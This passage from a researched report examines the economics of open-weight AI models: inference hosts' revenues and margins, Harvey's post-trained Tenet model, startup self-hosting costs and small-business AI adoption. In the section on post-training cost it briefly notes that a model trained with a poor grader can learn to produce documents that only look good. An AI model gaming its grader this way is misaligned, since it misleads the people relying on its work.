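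Three months later Nvidia licensed Groq's chip technology in a deal that press reports valued at about $20 billion. It also hired Groq's founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other engineers. *Groq’s $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia paid out Groq's investors as well. The licence was non-exclusive, so Groq could keep using its own designs. Groq also kept its cloud, but with minimal staff, according to ServerNews' *Круг замкнулся* (2026).

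The reported price was about seven times Groq's 2024 valuation, so its early backers did very well. But their gains came from its chip design, and Nvidia did not take the hosting business. Nvidia may have had other reasons for not buying the whole company, such as avoiding a merger review, but it would have had good reason to try if it had thought the hosting business was worth nearly as much as the design.

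In March 2026 Nvidia presented the Groq 3 LPX, its own system built on the licensed designs. In June Groq raised $650 million to rebuild as an inference cloud (Groq, 2026). Alex Davis of the investment firm Disruptive, which jointly led the round, became chairman, and Adam Winter was chief executive. Groq reported 13 data centres, five million developers and "trillions" of tokens a week. It planned to fill its data centres partly with LPX systems, which it would buy from Nvidia although they derive from Groq's own chip.

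In August Groq joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme, which certifies companies to build and run systems with Nvidia's processors. ServerNews noted that the announcement didn't make clear whether this included GPUs. Three days later Groq made it fairly clear that it did, raising another $350 million to serve customers who want "medium and larger sized clusters of Nvidia accelerated computing for training and inference", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Groq Raises $350 Million to Fund AI Inference Goals* (2026). The LPU can't train models, so Deutscher (2026), in *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding*, assumes that Groq will use Nvidia's GPUs for training. Nvidia planned to invest in the same round.

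Groq is still operating and aims to expand from 57 megawatts of capacity to more than 200 in 2027. On 10 October a hardware fault in one of its data centres disrupted a MiniMax model that it offers only to large customers, according to Pingoru's *Model Performance or Availability Issue* (2026), an entry on an outage-tracking site.

But anyone can now buy the hardware that once set Groq apart. When Nvidia put the LPX into full production in August, it named Nebius, a cloud company that competes with Groq, as the first customer to commit to it. Groq says only its engineers have run LPUs at scale. That advantage will shrink as Nebius and others gain experience, and some of Groq's most experienced people already work for Nvidia.

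Groq is also small compared with the leading GPU hosts. Even if "trillions" meant ten trillion tokens a week, that would be less than 4% of the volume Fireworks reports. When news of the June round first came out, The Next Web noted that Groq must produce tokens cheaply enough to compete with GPU hosts and developers' own APIs, and that a recent price cut by DeepSeek had made this harder. DeepSeek raised its prices in August, which has eased the pressure on Groq somewhat.

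### What the accounts show

Cerebras, a listed company, had a gross margin of 49% on its cloud business in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 41% on its hardware, according to GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter* (2026). A host can evidently sell fast tokens for about twice the direct cost of producing them.

Cerebras then ran short of machines and leased back some of the systems it had supplied to cloud customers. This lowered its gross margin by about five percentage points, according to a report on Webull about its earnings call. Under standard accounting, the whole company's gross margin fell from 45% in the first quarter to 14% in the second. Cerebras (2026) prefers a "core" figure of 41% for the second quarter, which excludes several items, including stock pay and data-centre costs that it passes on to customers.

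The core figure also leaves out warrants, which give large customers the right to buy Cerebras shares and are in effect a discount. In the third quarter they reduced revenue by $36.4 million, about 17% of the $210.8 million that remained, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) gives a gross margin of 20% for that quarter, compared with the 35.7% analysts had expected. Management expects margins to improve as new data centres open, and is targeting more than 60% in the long term.

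Cerebras's cloud revenue grew 265% in a year, to $141.9 million. It had plenty of customers, but having to get scarce capacity back from the companies that held it hurt its margin. This supports the sceptics' argument that owners of machines do better than firms selling tokens.

However, Cerebras's accounts are an imperfect test of whether hosting open models is profitable, because the company also makes chips and depends heavily on OpenAI, a closed laboratory. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports a backlog of $26 billion, a significant part of it from OpenAI, and an adjusted operating margin of minus 14%, better than the minus 24% Cerebras had forecast.

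The other hosts are private and choose which figures to publish. Fireworks announced $1.5 billion in new funding at a valuation of $17.5 billion, up from $4 billion the previous October. Deutscher (2026), in *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud*, reported in July that Together had raised $800 million. Activant puts Together's valuation at $8.3 billion and its annualised revenue above $1 billion. Baseten was raising $1.5 billion in June, part at a valuation of $11 billion and part at $13 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Baseten raises $1.5bn at up to $13bn for AI inference*. DeepInfra, which competes mainly on low token prices, publishes no accounts.

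| Host | Revenue | Margin | What it sells besides standard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | Over $1 billion a year (company figure) | Not published | Fine-tuning, and hosting of customised models |
| Together AI | Over $1 billion a year (investor's report) | Not published | Whole machines, reserved capacity, post-training |
| Baseten | Not published | Not published | Managed hosting of models that customers own |
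| DeepInfra | Not published | Not published | Dedicated machines |
| Cerebras | $211 million in the third quarter of 2026 | 20% gross; operating loss | Its own chips and very fast inference |

Investors expect these companies to make money, but their investments don't show that any of them already do. A host with $1.5 billion in the bank can sell below cost for a long time to win customers. Some of the money goes to Nvidia, which invested in Fireworks' latest round and supplies processors to the hosts.

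Fireworks employed about 200 people in July, according to Quartz (2026). Even if each cost $500,000 a year, payroll would be about a tenth of its revenue. Whether Fireworks is profitable therefore depends mostly on what it pays for computing, which it has not published.

### Identical models and different services

In economic theory, if new hosts can freely enter the market and offer the same model, competition should reduce their profits to an ordinary return. Kilo argued in 2025 that hosts were the ones earning money from open models, since they collected most of the revenue, but a host can collect a lot of revenue and still earn only an ordinary return. To earn more than that for long, it needs lower costs than its rivals or a service they can't easily match.

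Better software can lower costs. The deepest layer consists of kernels, small programs that each tell a GPU how to carry out a single operation. Together employs 15 to 20 people to work on kernels, including Tri Dao, the creator of a widely used one called FlashAttention. On Nvidia's H100, the third version of FlashAttention reached 60% of the chip's theoretical speed on long texts, while Nvidia's own software reached 32%. On the next generation of chips, the figures were 72% and 55%, but Nvidia soon copied the techniques and caught up.

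Based on industry interviews, Activant puts the remaining advantage of private software over free software at about 10% for standard models. In the example with eight GPUs at 30% utilisation, a 10% gain in speed would cut the cost per million tokens from $4.44 to $4.04. Raising utilisation from 30% to 35% would cut it to $3.81. A provider hosting standard models may therefore gain more from a few extra customers at quiet times than from a team of kernel engineers making its software faster.

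The software advantage may also disappear. AI agents can already do some of this tuning, and Together sells a product that uses them to retune a customer's service as its traffic changes. Dao expects AI to be able to write good kernels within one or two years. On that basis, Activant estimates that independent hosts will lose their technical lead in about 18 to 24 months.

For now the lead is large enough to interest Microsoft, which added Fireworks' software to its Foundry platform in March 2026. Activant regards this as the best evidence that the engineering is hard to reproduce, since Microsoft could have afforded to build its own software. But it also thinks the deal weakens Fireworks' long-term position, because Microsoft keeps the customer relationship and stores the fine-tuned models that customers bring. If Microsoft's own software catches up, Microsoft could replace Fireworks without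 most of those customers having to change anything.

Hosts can also compete on reliability and trust. A business that has had trouble with a cheap host may pay more for one that stays up, but it can't easily judge a host's security in advance. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) notified customers of a leak involving some of the prompts they had sent in June and July. A hospital could care more about avoiding a leak like that than about saving a few cents per million tokens. Baseten competes on reliability and trust more than most hosts do. It runs standard serving programs instead of writing its own, and sells automatic scaling and protection against failures.

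Customised models are a stronger answer to the theory. Fireworks says more than 95% of its tokens come from models that customers have specialised with their own data. Other hosts can't offer these models just by downloading the public files. According to Activant, Fireworks also doesn't let customers export the weights they have trained there, so a customer who leaves has to train the model again. Customers can still do that with the original model and their own data, which limits how much Fireworks can charge.

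Suppose a customer spends $1 million a year with its host, and retraining and testing the model elsewhere would cost $200,000. If the customer plans one year ahead, the host can charge up to 20% more than a rival before switching would save the customer money. If it plans two years ahead, the limit is 10%. A premium of this size is enough for a decent profit in a business with thin margins, but far less than the premium a supplier could charge for a model with no substitute.

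The 95% is also a share of tokens, not revenue. Fireworks' specialised models average 7 cents per million tokens, which is not a premium price. Its chief executive, Lin Qiao, told CNBC that they cost customers five to ten times less than closed models of the same quality. A host that has to charge so much less than closed models can earn a good margin only if its own costs are lower still.

Companies that choose open weights to avoid depending on one supplier may therefore end up depending on one host. Baseten has built its business around this concern and lets customers keep full possession of their weights and code. Together uses open-source software for one important kind of post-training, so customers can also move the resulting model elsewhere. Activant, an investment firm that looks at the question from the seller's side, expects hosts that retain customers to earn more in the long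 run.

Some hosts try to keep customers by selling other services alongside inference. Modal gets more than a third of its roughly $300 million in annualised revenue from sandboxes, isolated environments in which AI agents can run code without damaging anything else. A customer would have to rebuild part of its system to move its sandboxes to another host. But the customer can keep them at Modal and buy tokens from whichever host is cheapest, so the sandboxes do little to protect Modal's margin on inference.

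Inference providers have the most trouble keeping their largest customers. Cursor, which Fireworks names as a leading customer, trained its Composer 2 model entirely on Fireworks' machines and served it from there. But Cursor now belongs to SpaceX. According to Activant, SpaceX's AI company, xAI, uses SGLang to run its Grok models and part of their training on more than 100,000 GPUs. SpaceX could probably afford to retrain Composer on those GPUs and take the work away from Fireworks. A startup with a few engineers and no data centre would find it much harder to bring its work in-house, so providers may earn their best margins from small customers.

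## What startups and small businesses gain

A startup that builds AI products buys tokens, so a lower token price reduces its next bill. It can save money even if its host earns a healthy margin, as long as a closed developer would charge much more. Small businesses save less directly. A dental practice or a shoe shop usually pays a fixed subscription for software, so it saves only if the software company lowers its price.

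### Harvey's margin

A popular AI product can be expensive to run. Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, had a gross margin of about 50% at the start of 2026 and minus 50% by June, Constantin writes, citing Bloomberg. For every $100 customers paid, the direct cost of serving them rose from about $50 to $150.

Customers started using Harvey's AI agents far more after an update in March, and the company says its token use has grown twentyfold this year. OpenAI and Anthropic charge business customers by usage, but Harvey's income evidently did not grow as fast as its customers' usage. The email program with the flat monthly fee has the same problem on a smaller scale.

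In August Harvey introduced Tenet, its first model, post-trained on Kimi K3. People familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Harvey's gross margin turned positive again after this launch and other changes in how the company uses AI. Constantin gives no figure for the new margin, and Harvey would not discuss its finances. To break even, Harvey had to cut its direct costs by a third relative to revenue, and getting back to a 50% margin would take a cut of two thirds in total.

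Tenet is very unlikely to have done all of this by itself. When Harvey announced it in *Tenet Research Preview*, the company was still planning to add computing capacity to bring its work "from research to production", and Constantin's article appeared only about a month later. Harvey may also have moved some work to unmodified open models, or used fewer tokens per task. Anthropic's price cuts around the same time would have helped even if Harvey had changed nothing. The case is good evidence that renting closed models can ruin a startup's margin, but weaker evidence that an in-house model can restore it.

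Harvey also has far more money than most startups. It has raised more than $1.5 billion since 2022 and has more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue, according to *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (Ambrogi, 2026). A company with ten employees and little cash could not have survived a margin of minus 50% for long enough to train its own model.

### What Tenet can do

Harvey tested Tenet on its own Legal Agent Benchmark. In each task, an AI agent gets a client's files and a short request like one a law partner would make, and has to write the finished document. Another model grades the document against a list of criteria, about 50 on average, and the agent passes only if the document meets all of them.

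Fireworks AI's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work* reports that Tenet, the post-trained model, passed 19.7% of the tasks, compared with 10.8% for the original Kimi K3. Each attempt cost $5.92 with Tenet and $5.62 with K3, so a fully successful document cost about $30 with Tenet and $52 with K3. A lawyer would still have to find the mistakes in the roughly four in five Tenet documents that failed, although many of those might be useful drafts.

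The scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. According to Kimi, Moonshot's product website, the unmodified K3 passed 26.7% of tasks when the firm Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark. That is higher than Tenet's score in Harvey's test, but Artificial Analysis uses different software around the model and a different grader, so the two scores are not comparable.

Fireworks reports that Tenet scored 74.0% on a separate test of corporate legal work, up from 58.8% for K3. But Harvey found that K3 reached 67.5% without extra training when it ran inside Harvey's own software, so the software accounts for more than half of the improvement. Fireworks, which trained Tenet with Harvey and sells such training to others, doesn't mention this.

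Harvey reports larger savings on narrower jobs. One of its products fills in a table with answers taken from as many as 10,000 documents. Harvey post-trained Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 for this job and says it gave better answers and citations than the strongest alternatives, at about a tenth of their cost per table cell. In August, the company was still planning to add this and similar work to its products over time.

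### Sending easy and hard work to different models

Harvey still rents closed models. According to Constantin, Anthropic has told investors that Harvey relies on Opus for the most difficult work. Harvey's co-founder Gabe Pereyra says much the same in The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. The company sends each task to whichever model suits it, and Tenet is one more option.

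A startup can sort requests in advance, for example by sending routine document searches to its own model and merger agreements to Opus. Or it can try the cheap model first, check the answer, and repeat the job with the closed model if the answer fails. In that case,

average cost per request = cheap model + check + (share that fails × closed model)

Suppose the cheap model costs 2 cents per request, the check 1 cent and the closed model 10 cents. If 20% of the cheap model's answers fail the check and those requests go to the closed model, the average request costs 5 cents, half as much as sending everything to the closed model. If 70% fail, the average is 10 cents and the business saves nothing. Customers with difficult requests also wait longer, because two models handle them one after the other.

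The check has to be cheap and catch most bad answers. Software can easily confirm that a quotation appears in a contract, but detecting that a memo has left out the most important clause is much harder.

A startup can also move most of its requests to an open model and still save little. Suppose that 80 out of 100 requests are easy and cost 2 cents each on a closed model, while the other 20 are long jobs that cost 50 cents each. The total is $11.60, and $10 of it comes from the long jobs. Even if the startup could run all the easy requests for free, its bill would fall by only 14%. Harvey's hardest tasks may likewise make up a far larger share of what it pays Anthropic than of the tasks it sends.

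Law firms have another reason to want several models. Pereyra says in Sourcery's *Harvey Co-Founder & Head of Applied Research on the Token Reckoning* that a law firm using only Anthropic's models would have trouble representing OpenAI. A firm can avoid this conflict by using an open-weight model on an independent host's machines.

### Decagon and other startups

Decagon, which makes customer-service agents, moved to open weights earlier than Harvey did, mainly for speed. Its chief executive writes in *Everyone is wrong about open source AI in the enterprise* (Zhang, 2026) that nobody will use a service agent that takes eight seconds to send each reply. Decagon needed small, fast models, which were good enough only after heavy fine-tuning for each task. Zhang says closed developers do not really sell that combination of small models and heavy fine-tuning, and calls the cost savings "real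 but secondary".

By July about 90% of Decagon's workloads ran on open models. Constantin's figure from September was that 80% of customer queries went through Decagon's own models. The two figures probably measure different things, since Decagon can use an open model that it has not trained. On 3 December the company announced another model, Arcus, for customer conversations, according to Decagon's *The Resource Hub*.

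Open weights let Decagon offer a faster product. Customers might have refused a slower one at any price, so a comparison of token prices would miss most of what the company gained.

Zhang thinks a new product should usually start with the best closed model, because nobody yet knows what customers will ask it to do. Once the requests become predictable, the startup can train a small model to handle them. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) describes a software company, SmartBear, that seems to have reached this point. It spent a year and a half finding out what AI could do, without worrying much about the cost, and is now testing whether open-weight models could handle some of its prompts more cheaply.

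Some other startups have only begun. Abridge, whose software writes up doctors' conversations with patients, is building a clinical model on Nvidia's open weights, Constantin reports. The corporate-card company Ramp raised $750 million in June and is considering training a model for the first time. Its co-chief executive, Karim Atiyeh, said this "made absolutely no sense a year ago". Constantin says Rogo, which sells AI software to banks, is making similar moves. Founders expect to save money this way, but it is too early to tell whether they will.

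A startup can also benefit from open weights while still buying closed models. Smartsheet, which makes software for managing work, mostly uses models from Anthropic and Amazon. Its chief executive, Rajeev Singh, told Kulp that most software companies are probably considering open-weight models as a hedge against price changes by closed developers.

### The cost of post-training

Harvey trained Tenet on about 150 of Nvidia's B300 processors over two months. Renting them for that long would cost about $660,000 at $3 an hour each, the rate assumed in the earlier hosting example, or $1.3 million at $6 an hour.

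Harvey trained the model on about 1,750 practice tasks and no customer data. According to The Next Web, it hired lawyers, partly through data companies such as Mercor and Snorkel, to invent disputes and case files and grade how well models handled them. At 50 criteria per task, that makes almost 90,000 criteria to check. Software generated some of the material, and experts reviewed and corrected it. If each task took a lawyer ten hours at $100 an hour, the tasks alone would cost $1.75 million.

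During training, the agent made more than 10,000 attempts at these tasks. Another open model, an earlier version of Kimi, graded the results. Harvey rewarded complete and accurate documents, and preferred attempts that used fewer tokens when the quality was the same. Harvey compared several graders before choosing one. The choice matters because a model trained with a poor grader can learn to write documents that only look good.

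Fine-tuning a model also requires skilled staff. Lu (2026) writes in *Introducing Decagon Labs* that Decagon has built up human annotators, testing systems, platforms for training and running models, and a research team. Zhang writes that most organisations lack the resources or expertise to fine-tune a model, and that the effort is worthwhile only for a valuable product already running at large scale.

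A company that customizes a model also has to redo some of the work when it switches to a newer one. Moonshot started selling Kimi K3.1 Pro two months after Harvey introduced Tenet, and the new model is much better at practical tasks than K3. Harvey can reuse its practice tasks and grader, but it trained Tenet's adjustments for K3, so it would have to test them on the newer model and probably retrain them.

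Suppose a startup spends $300,000 on post-training and cuts its model bill by 60%. If the bill was $50,000 a month, the startup recovers its money in ten months. If the bill was $5,000 a month, it needs more than eight years, and the model will be obsolete long before then.

Most young startups will therefore do better to rent an open model without modifying it, which may be enough for much of their work. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) quotes Dhruv Amin, a co-founder of the app-building company Anything, as saying that businesses that use the best closed models for ordinary agent work are "chartering a jet to cross the street". The chief executive of DevRev, another software company, told Gillin that open and closed models were almost equally accurate in a test of business tasks, but DevRev designed the test itself.

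### When self-hosting pays

A startup that has chosen an open model can pay a host by the token or rent a machine and run the model itself. Renting the eight GPUs from the hosting example at $24 an hour costs $17,520 for a 730-hour month. If a host charges $3 per million tokens for the same model, the startup breaks even at 5.84 billion tokens a month. At 5,000 tokens a second, the machine could produce 13.14 billion tokens a month, so the startup has to use about 44% of the machine's capacity to break even.

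A volume of 5.84 billion tokens a month is a lot for a young company. The email program in the earlier example used 11,000 tokens per message, counting both the prompt and the reply, so its maker would have to answer about 530,000 emails a month to reach that volume.

If the host charges only $1 per million tokens, the startup would need to use 17.52 billion tokens a month for self-hosting to break even, a third more than the machine can produce. Competition that pushes prices this low removes the financial reason for self-hosting, although a startup with very sensitive data may still prefer it.

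The rent is also only part of the cost. CueCloud's *Why Open-Source Models Haven't Killed the Big Dogs* adds half the time of an experienced engineer, at about $10,400 a month, a second machine in case the first one fails, and $1,500 for things like storage and monitoring. These costs change the example considerably:

| Monthly costs included | Total | Tokens needed at $3 per million | Share of one machine's capacity |
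|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | $17,520 | 5.84 billion | 44% |
| One machine and half an engineer | $27,920 | 9.3 billion | 71% |
| Two machines, half an engineer and $1,500 of other costs | $46,940 | 15.6 billion | 119% |

In the last case, one machine cannot produce enough tokens to cover the cost. The startup could also use the backup for ordinary requests, and would then have to keep both machines about 60% busy. But if one failed at a busy hour, the other could not handle all the traffic.

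CueCloud reaches a similar result for Llama 3.3 70B, a smaller model, using Nvidia's published speeds. At about 25% utilisation, renting two GPUs costs the same as buying the tokens from Together AI. The engineer, the backup and the other expenses bring the bill to about $24,000 a month, and self-hosting then breaks even only if the first pair of GPUs runs at full capacity all month. CueCloud's founder is starting a hosting company and so has a reason to stress these difficulties, but readers can easily substitute their own assumptions. A company that already employs such an engineer, or runs several models that can share one backup, would pay less.

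### Security checks and Chinese models

The developer of a closed model tests its safety and keeps control of it afterwards. In *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, Falconer (2026) warns that a company using an open model has to do this work itself, and that a small number of fine-tuning examples can undo a model's safety training. Falconer, who works for the data company Confluent, advises most businesses to rent open models from an inference provider. The provider can keep the machines running, but a startup still has to test whether the model behaves well in its own product.

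Kulp adds that companies should check where a model came from, to avoid malware. A startup with three engineers may have no one who knows how to do this, even though large customers often ask about security before signing a contract.

Customers may object to a Chinese model even if it runs on American machines. Harman Kaur, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company Tanium, told Kulp that Chinese open-weight models "tend to perform better" but that she did not know whether Tanium wanted to offer them to its customers. Tanium was evaluating Inkling, a model from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab. Fitz Nowlan of SmartBear was less worried because he thought political bias was unlikely to affect the technical work he had in mind.

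Harvey accepted this risk for a product that handles confidential legal documents. Running Kimi K3 on another company's machines does not send those documents to Moonshot. But The Next Web points out that a European law firm using Tenet has to rely on documentation that begins with a developer in Beijing. Abridge avoids this objection by building on Nvidia's weights.

Harvey also says it wants to let law firms build their own specialised models. If firms built these by fine-tuning K3 on Harvey's platform, Harvey might need Moonshot's agreement under the hosting clause, because its revenue is about 20 times the threshold.

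### How small businesses use AI

Most small businesses don't build AI products, and many don't use AI at all. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of US firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI in their operations, compared with less than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees. Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In retail, only about 14% of businesses used AI.

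The gap remained in August, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI, according to Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*, which charts the same Census survey.

The European Union has a similar gap. In 2024, 11% of small companies, 21% of medium-sized ones and 41% of large ones used AI, according to Eurostat figures in Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026). In 2025, the share of businesses using AI ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to Eurostat results in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

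These surveys may undercount AI that employees use on their own initiative. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper published by the Census Bureau, finds that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function, while 23% had workers who used it for their tasks. Some of those workers' firms had not formally adopted AI. Even among the firms that had, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing.

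JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks payments by 4.6 million small firms with accounts at the bank. In 2025, 12% of them paid for a generative AI service, twice as many as in 2024. Only 1.9% paid for AI infrastructure. Nearly three quarters of the firms that paid for any AI bought just one service.

The typical firm that started paying for AI in 2024 spent about $20 a month at first and about $28 two years later. That is enough for one or two chatbot subscriptions but far too little to rent a GPU.

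Some small companies build their own AI. Figures from INE, Spain's statistics office, suggest that among companies using AI, 22% of those with 10 to 49 employees had their own staff develop it, compared with 34% of those with at least 250. The figures may be several years old, and they can include AI much simpler than a language model.

JPMorganChase did not count free tools or AI features inside other software, but small businesses probably encounter open-weight models mostly through such features. For example, a hair salon may use a booking system whose maker pays a host to run an open model, and the salon's owner may not know which model suggests the appointment times. Neither the bank's records nor the Census question about AI use measures how many small businesses rely on open weights.

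### Whether savings reach small businesses

If the online shop in the earlier example gets 100 emails a day, the company that makes its email program saves about $42 a month, at list prices and with caching, by switching from Claude Opus 5.5 to Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the company passes on all of that saving, the shop saves about $500 a year. A shop that gets five emails a day would save about $2 a month.

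How much the software company passes on depends partly on its competitors. Anyone can rent K3.1 Pro, so if one company keeps the $42, a competitor can switch to the same model and offer the shop a lower price. But when a company saves money with a model that only it has, its competitors' costs stay the same, so they are no better able to cut prices. Legora, a Swedish startup that competes with Harvey for law firms, can download Kimi K3 but not Tenet. Post-training may therefore raise a startup's profits without doing much for its customers, at least until its competitors train something as good.

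Tokens are also often a small part of what customers pay for. If a $30 subscription to accounting software includes $3 worth of tokens and token prices fall by 60%, passing on the entire saving would cut the subscription price by $1.80, or 6%. Few small businesses would switch software for that, so the supplier is under little pressure to lower the price.

The supplier might instead offer more for the same price, for example by raising the email program's monthly limit or having it handle phone calls too.

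Heavy users have far more to gain than light ones. In Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, the median firm spends $11.38 per employee per month on AI, and the top 1% spend $7,450. If open weights halved these costs, a five-person firm would save about $28 a month at the median and more than $18,000 in the top 1%. The heavy spender is probably a startup that builds software with AI agents, while the firm at the median is more like a shop or a small office.

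Harvey and Fireworks have published the cost of completing a legal task with Tenet, but not whether law firms now pay less for Harvey's software. Harvey's margin recovered, which suggests the company kept at least part of the saving, since the margin would have stayed negative if Harvey had passed on all of it.

Following the prices and usage limits of many software products would give better evidence, but few companies announce when they switch to open models.

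### Small models on a business's own computers

A small business can also run an open-weight model itself, without the software company. The main limit is memory. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 13.5 gigabytes, so it fits on a well-equipped laptop. An accountant could use it to sort invoices or summarise letters without sending clients' documents to anyone. Once the accountant has the computer, the only running cost is electricity.

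Small models can do demanding work if someone trains them for it. The companies Harvey and Engram trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to search a law firm's old cases, using invented records. They report that it performed about as well as leading closed models and cut the cost per query by 90%. For the same number of tokens, it met about five times as many of the graders' criteria as other models of its size. The ordinary Qwen model that an accountant might download doesn't include this training.

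Some much larger models can also run in an office. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studios, Apple's compact desktop computers, according to *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026). If the two machines cost $15,000 together, a business that pays for ten chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month each would need more than six years to recover the money. It would have to value privacy or independence highly to choose the machines over the subscriptions.

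The business also has no supplier to call if the model stops working after an update or gives a client bad advice. A local IT company could install and maintain such models for many small firms at once, but the accountant would then be paying a monthly fee again.

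## Why closed models still take most of the spending

Most businesses rent AI models instead of running them on their own computers. Most of what they pay still goes to the developers of closed models, although open models cost far less per token. If open models are nearly as good, these customers are either wasting money or paying for something that price lists and benchmarks don't show. Nagle and Yue tried to estimate this extra spending.

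### The puzzle of 2025

Nagle and Yue collected daily figures from OpenRouter between May and September 2025 on how many tokens each model handled, which hosts offered it and what they charged. They combined these with test scores from Artificial Analysis and from LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. On average, open models handled 21% of the tokens and brought in 4% of the revenue. In one September week, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on those of DeepSeek, the highest-earning developer of open models.

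Closed models cost about six times as much per token as open ones. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the open models that people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones. The average time open developers took to match the best closed model's GPQA score also fell, from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks a year later.

Price and test scores did not explain why customers used closed models more. Open models handled 63% to 88% fewer tokens than closed models with similar prices and scores, depending on which tests Nagle and Yue included, although some versions of the calculation were too imprecise to be statistically significant. For example, customers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 far more than Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B, even though Qwen scored higher on both GPQA and a programming test and cost 18 cents per million input tokens, compared with $2 for GPT-4.1.

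The paper used a simulation to estimate the possible savings. For each week of the summer and each closed model in use, the simulation searched for an open model that scored higher and cost less. There was one for 92% of the closed models, which handled 79% of all closed-model tokens. Moving this traffic to the open models would have cut the average price by 71% and raised the average test score by 14%. Over 14 weeks, OpenRouter's customers would have saved between $28 million and $38 million, depending on the test and on whether they chose the cheapest, the best or the best-value replacement.

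Nagle and Yue then applied the middle savings rate to an estimate of what all customers would spend on model APIs in 2025:

$35.1 billion × 70.6% = $24.8 billion

### How solid the savings estimate is

The simulation assumes that a model with a higher test score is better. Nagle and Yue ran it separately for each of four tests, so an open model could replace a closed one by scoring higher on science questions even if it was worse at programming. Customers may also care about qualities that none of the tests measure, such as how often a model invents facts.

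The simulation also assumes that every customer can buy from the cheapest host, which may be slow or unreliable. Moving so much traffic would have roughly quadrupled the use of open models, and hosts probably could not have found enough processors without raising prices. Eastwood adds that the estimate leaves out the cost of switching. It also assumes that the new model would need as many tokens for each job as the old one.

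The market total is even less certain. The estimate starts from a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which put API spending at $3.5 billion in 2024 and $8.4 billion in the first half of 2025. Nagle and Yue assumed exponential growth, so spending in the second half of 2025 would be $26.7 billion, more than three times the first half's total. Two slower growth curves in an appendix give totals of $21.2 billion and $24.9 billion for the year. At the same savings rate, customers would have saved about $15 billion or $17.6 billion. Starting from Google's token counts or OpenAI's estimated API revenue instead gives a larger market and larger savings, up to $48.3 billion.

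Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open models had not existed, and their users had moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, those users would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more across the whole market. The figure is small partly because few people used open models, and partly because some closed models were cheap too. Some of the $24.8 billion therefore has little to do with openness, because a customer using an old, expensive closed model could also have saved money by choosing a newer closed one.

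The estimate is most useful as a rough measure of how much customers were paying for everything that prices and test scores leave out. It cannot show whether they paid more for good reasons or out of ignorance or habit. The events of 2026 help distinguish these explanations, because many customers started using open models that year.

### Most of the tokens, a seventh of the money

Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, publishes monthly figures on the use of its gateway. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models handled less than 10% of the gateway's tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. But they accounted for only 14% of estimated spending in August.

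Based on these shares, closed-model tokens cost 7.8 times as much as open-model tokens on average. Suppose customers spent $100 on 100 million tokens. They would have paid $14 for 56 million open-model tokens, or 25 cents per million, and $86 for 44 million closed-model tokens, or $1.95 per million.

The same calculation works for earlier months, using figures from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) and Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026):

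| Month in 2026 | Open models' share of tokens | Open models' share of spending | Price of a closed token relative to an open one |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | Just under 4% | About 10 times |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6 times |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 times |

The ratio fell in July because customers started using Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Vercel calls Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 the first open-weight models to take a meaningful share of work from closed models.

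Open models' share of tokens kept growing. On 19 October, heise online (2026) reported that it had passed 70% on Vercel's gateway. If closed tokens still cost 7.8 times as much as open ones, open models would account for about 23% of spending. At that price ratio, they would need 89% of tokens to account for half of spending.

Open models' share of OpenRouter traffic also grew. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, studied more than 100 trillion tokens of that traffic and found that open models had reached about a third of use by late 2025. They thought the share had settled at roughly 30%, but it was much higher in 2026. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026), a June post revised at the end of August, puts open models at 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens, counting only traffic to models named in the data.

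Customers probably moved to open models because better ones were launched, more than because open models became cheaper relative to closed ones. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open models' share jumped when strong new ones came out and stayed higher afterwards. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, found that the typical closed model's list price was 5.6 times the typical open model's, with no clear change in that ratio since 2023. However, the margin of error is wide enough that the ratio could have shrunk by about a quarter each year or grown by 86%.

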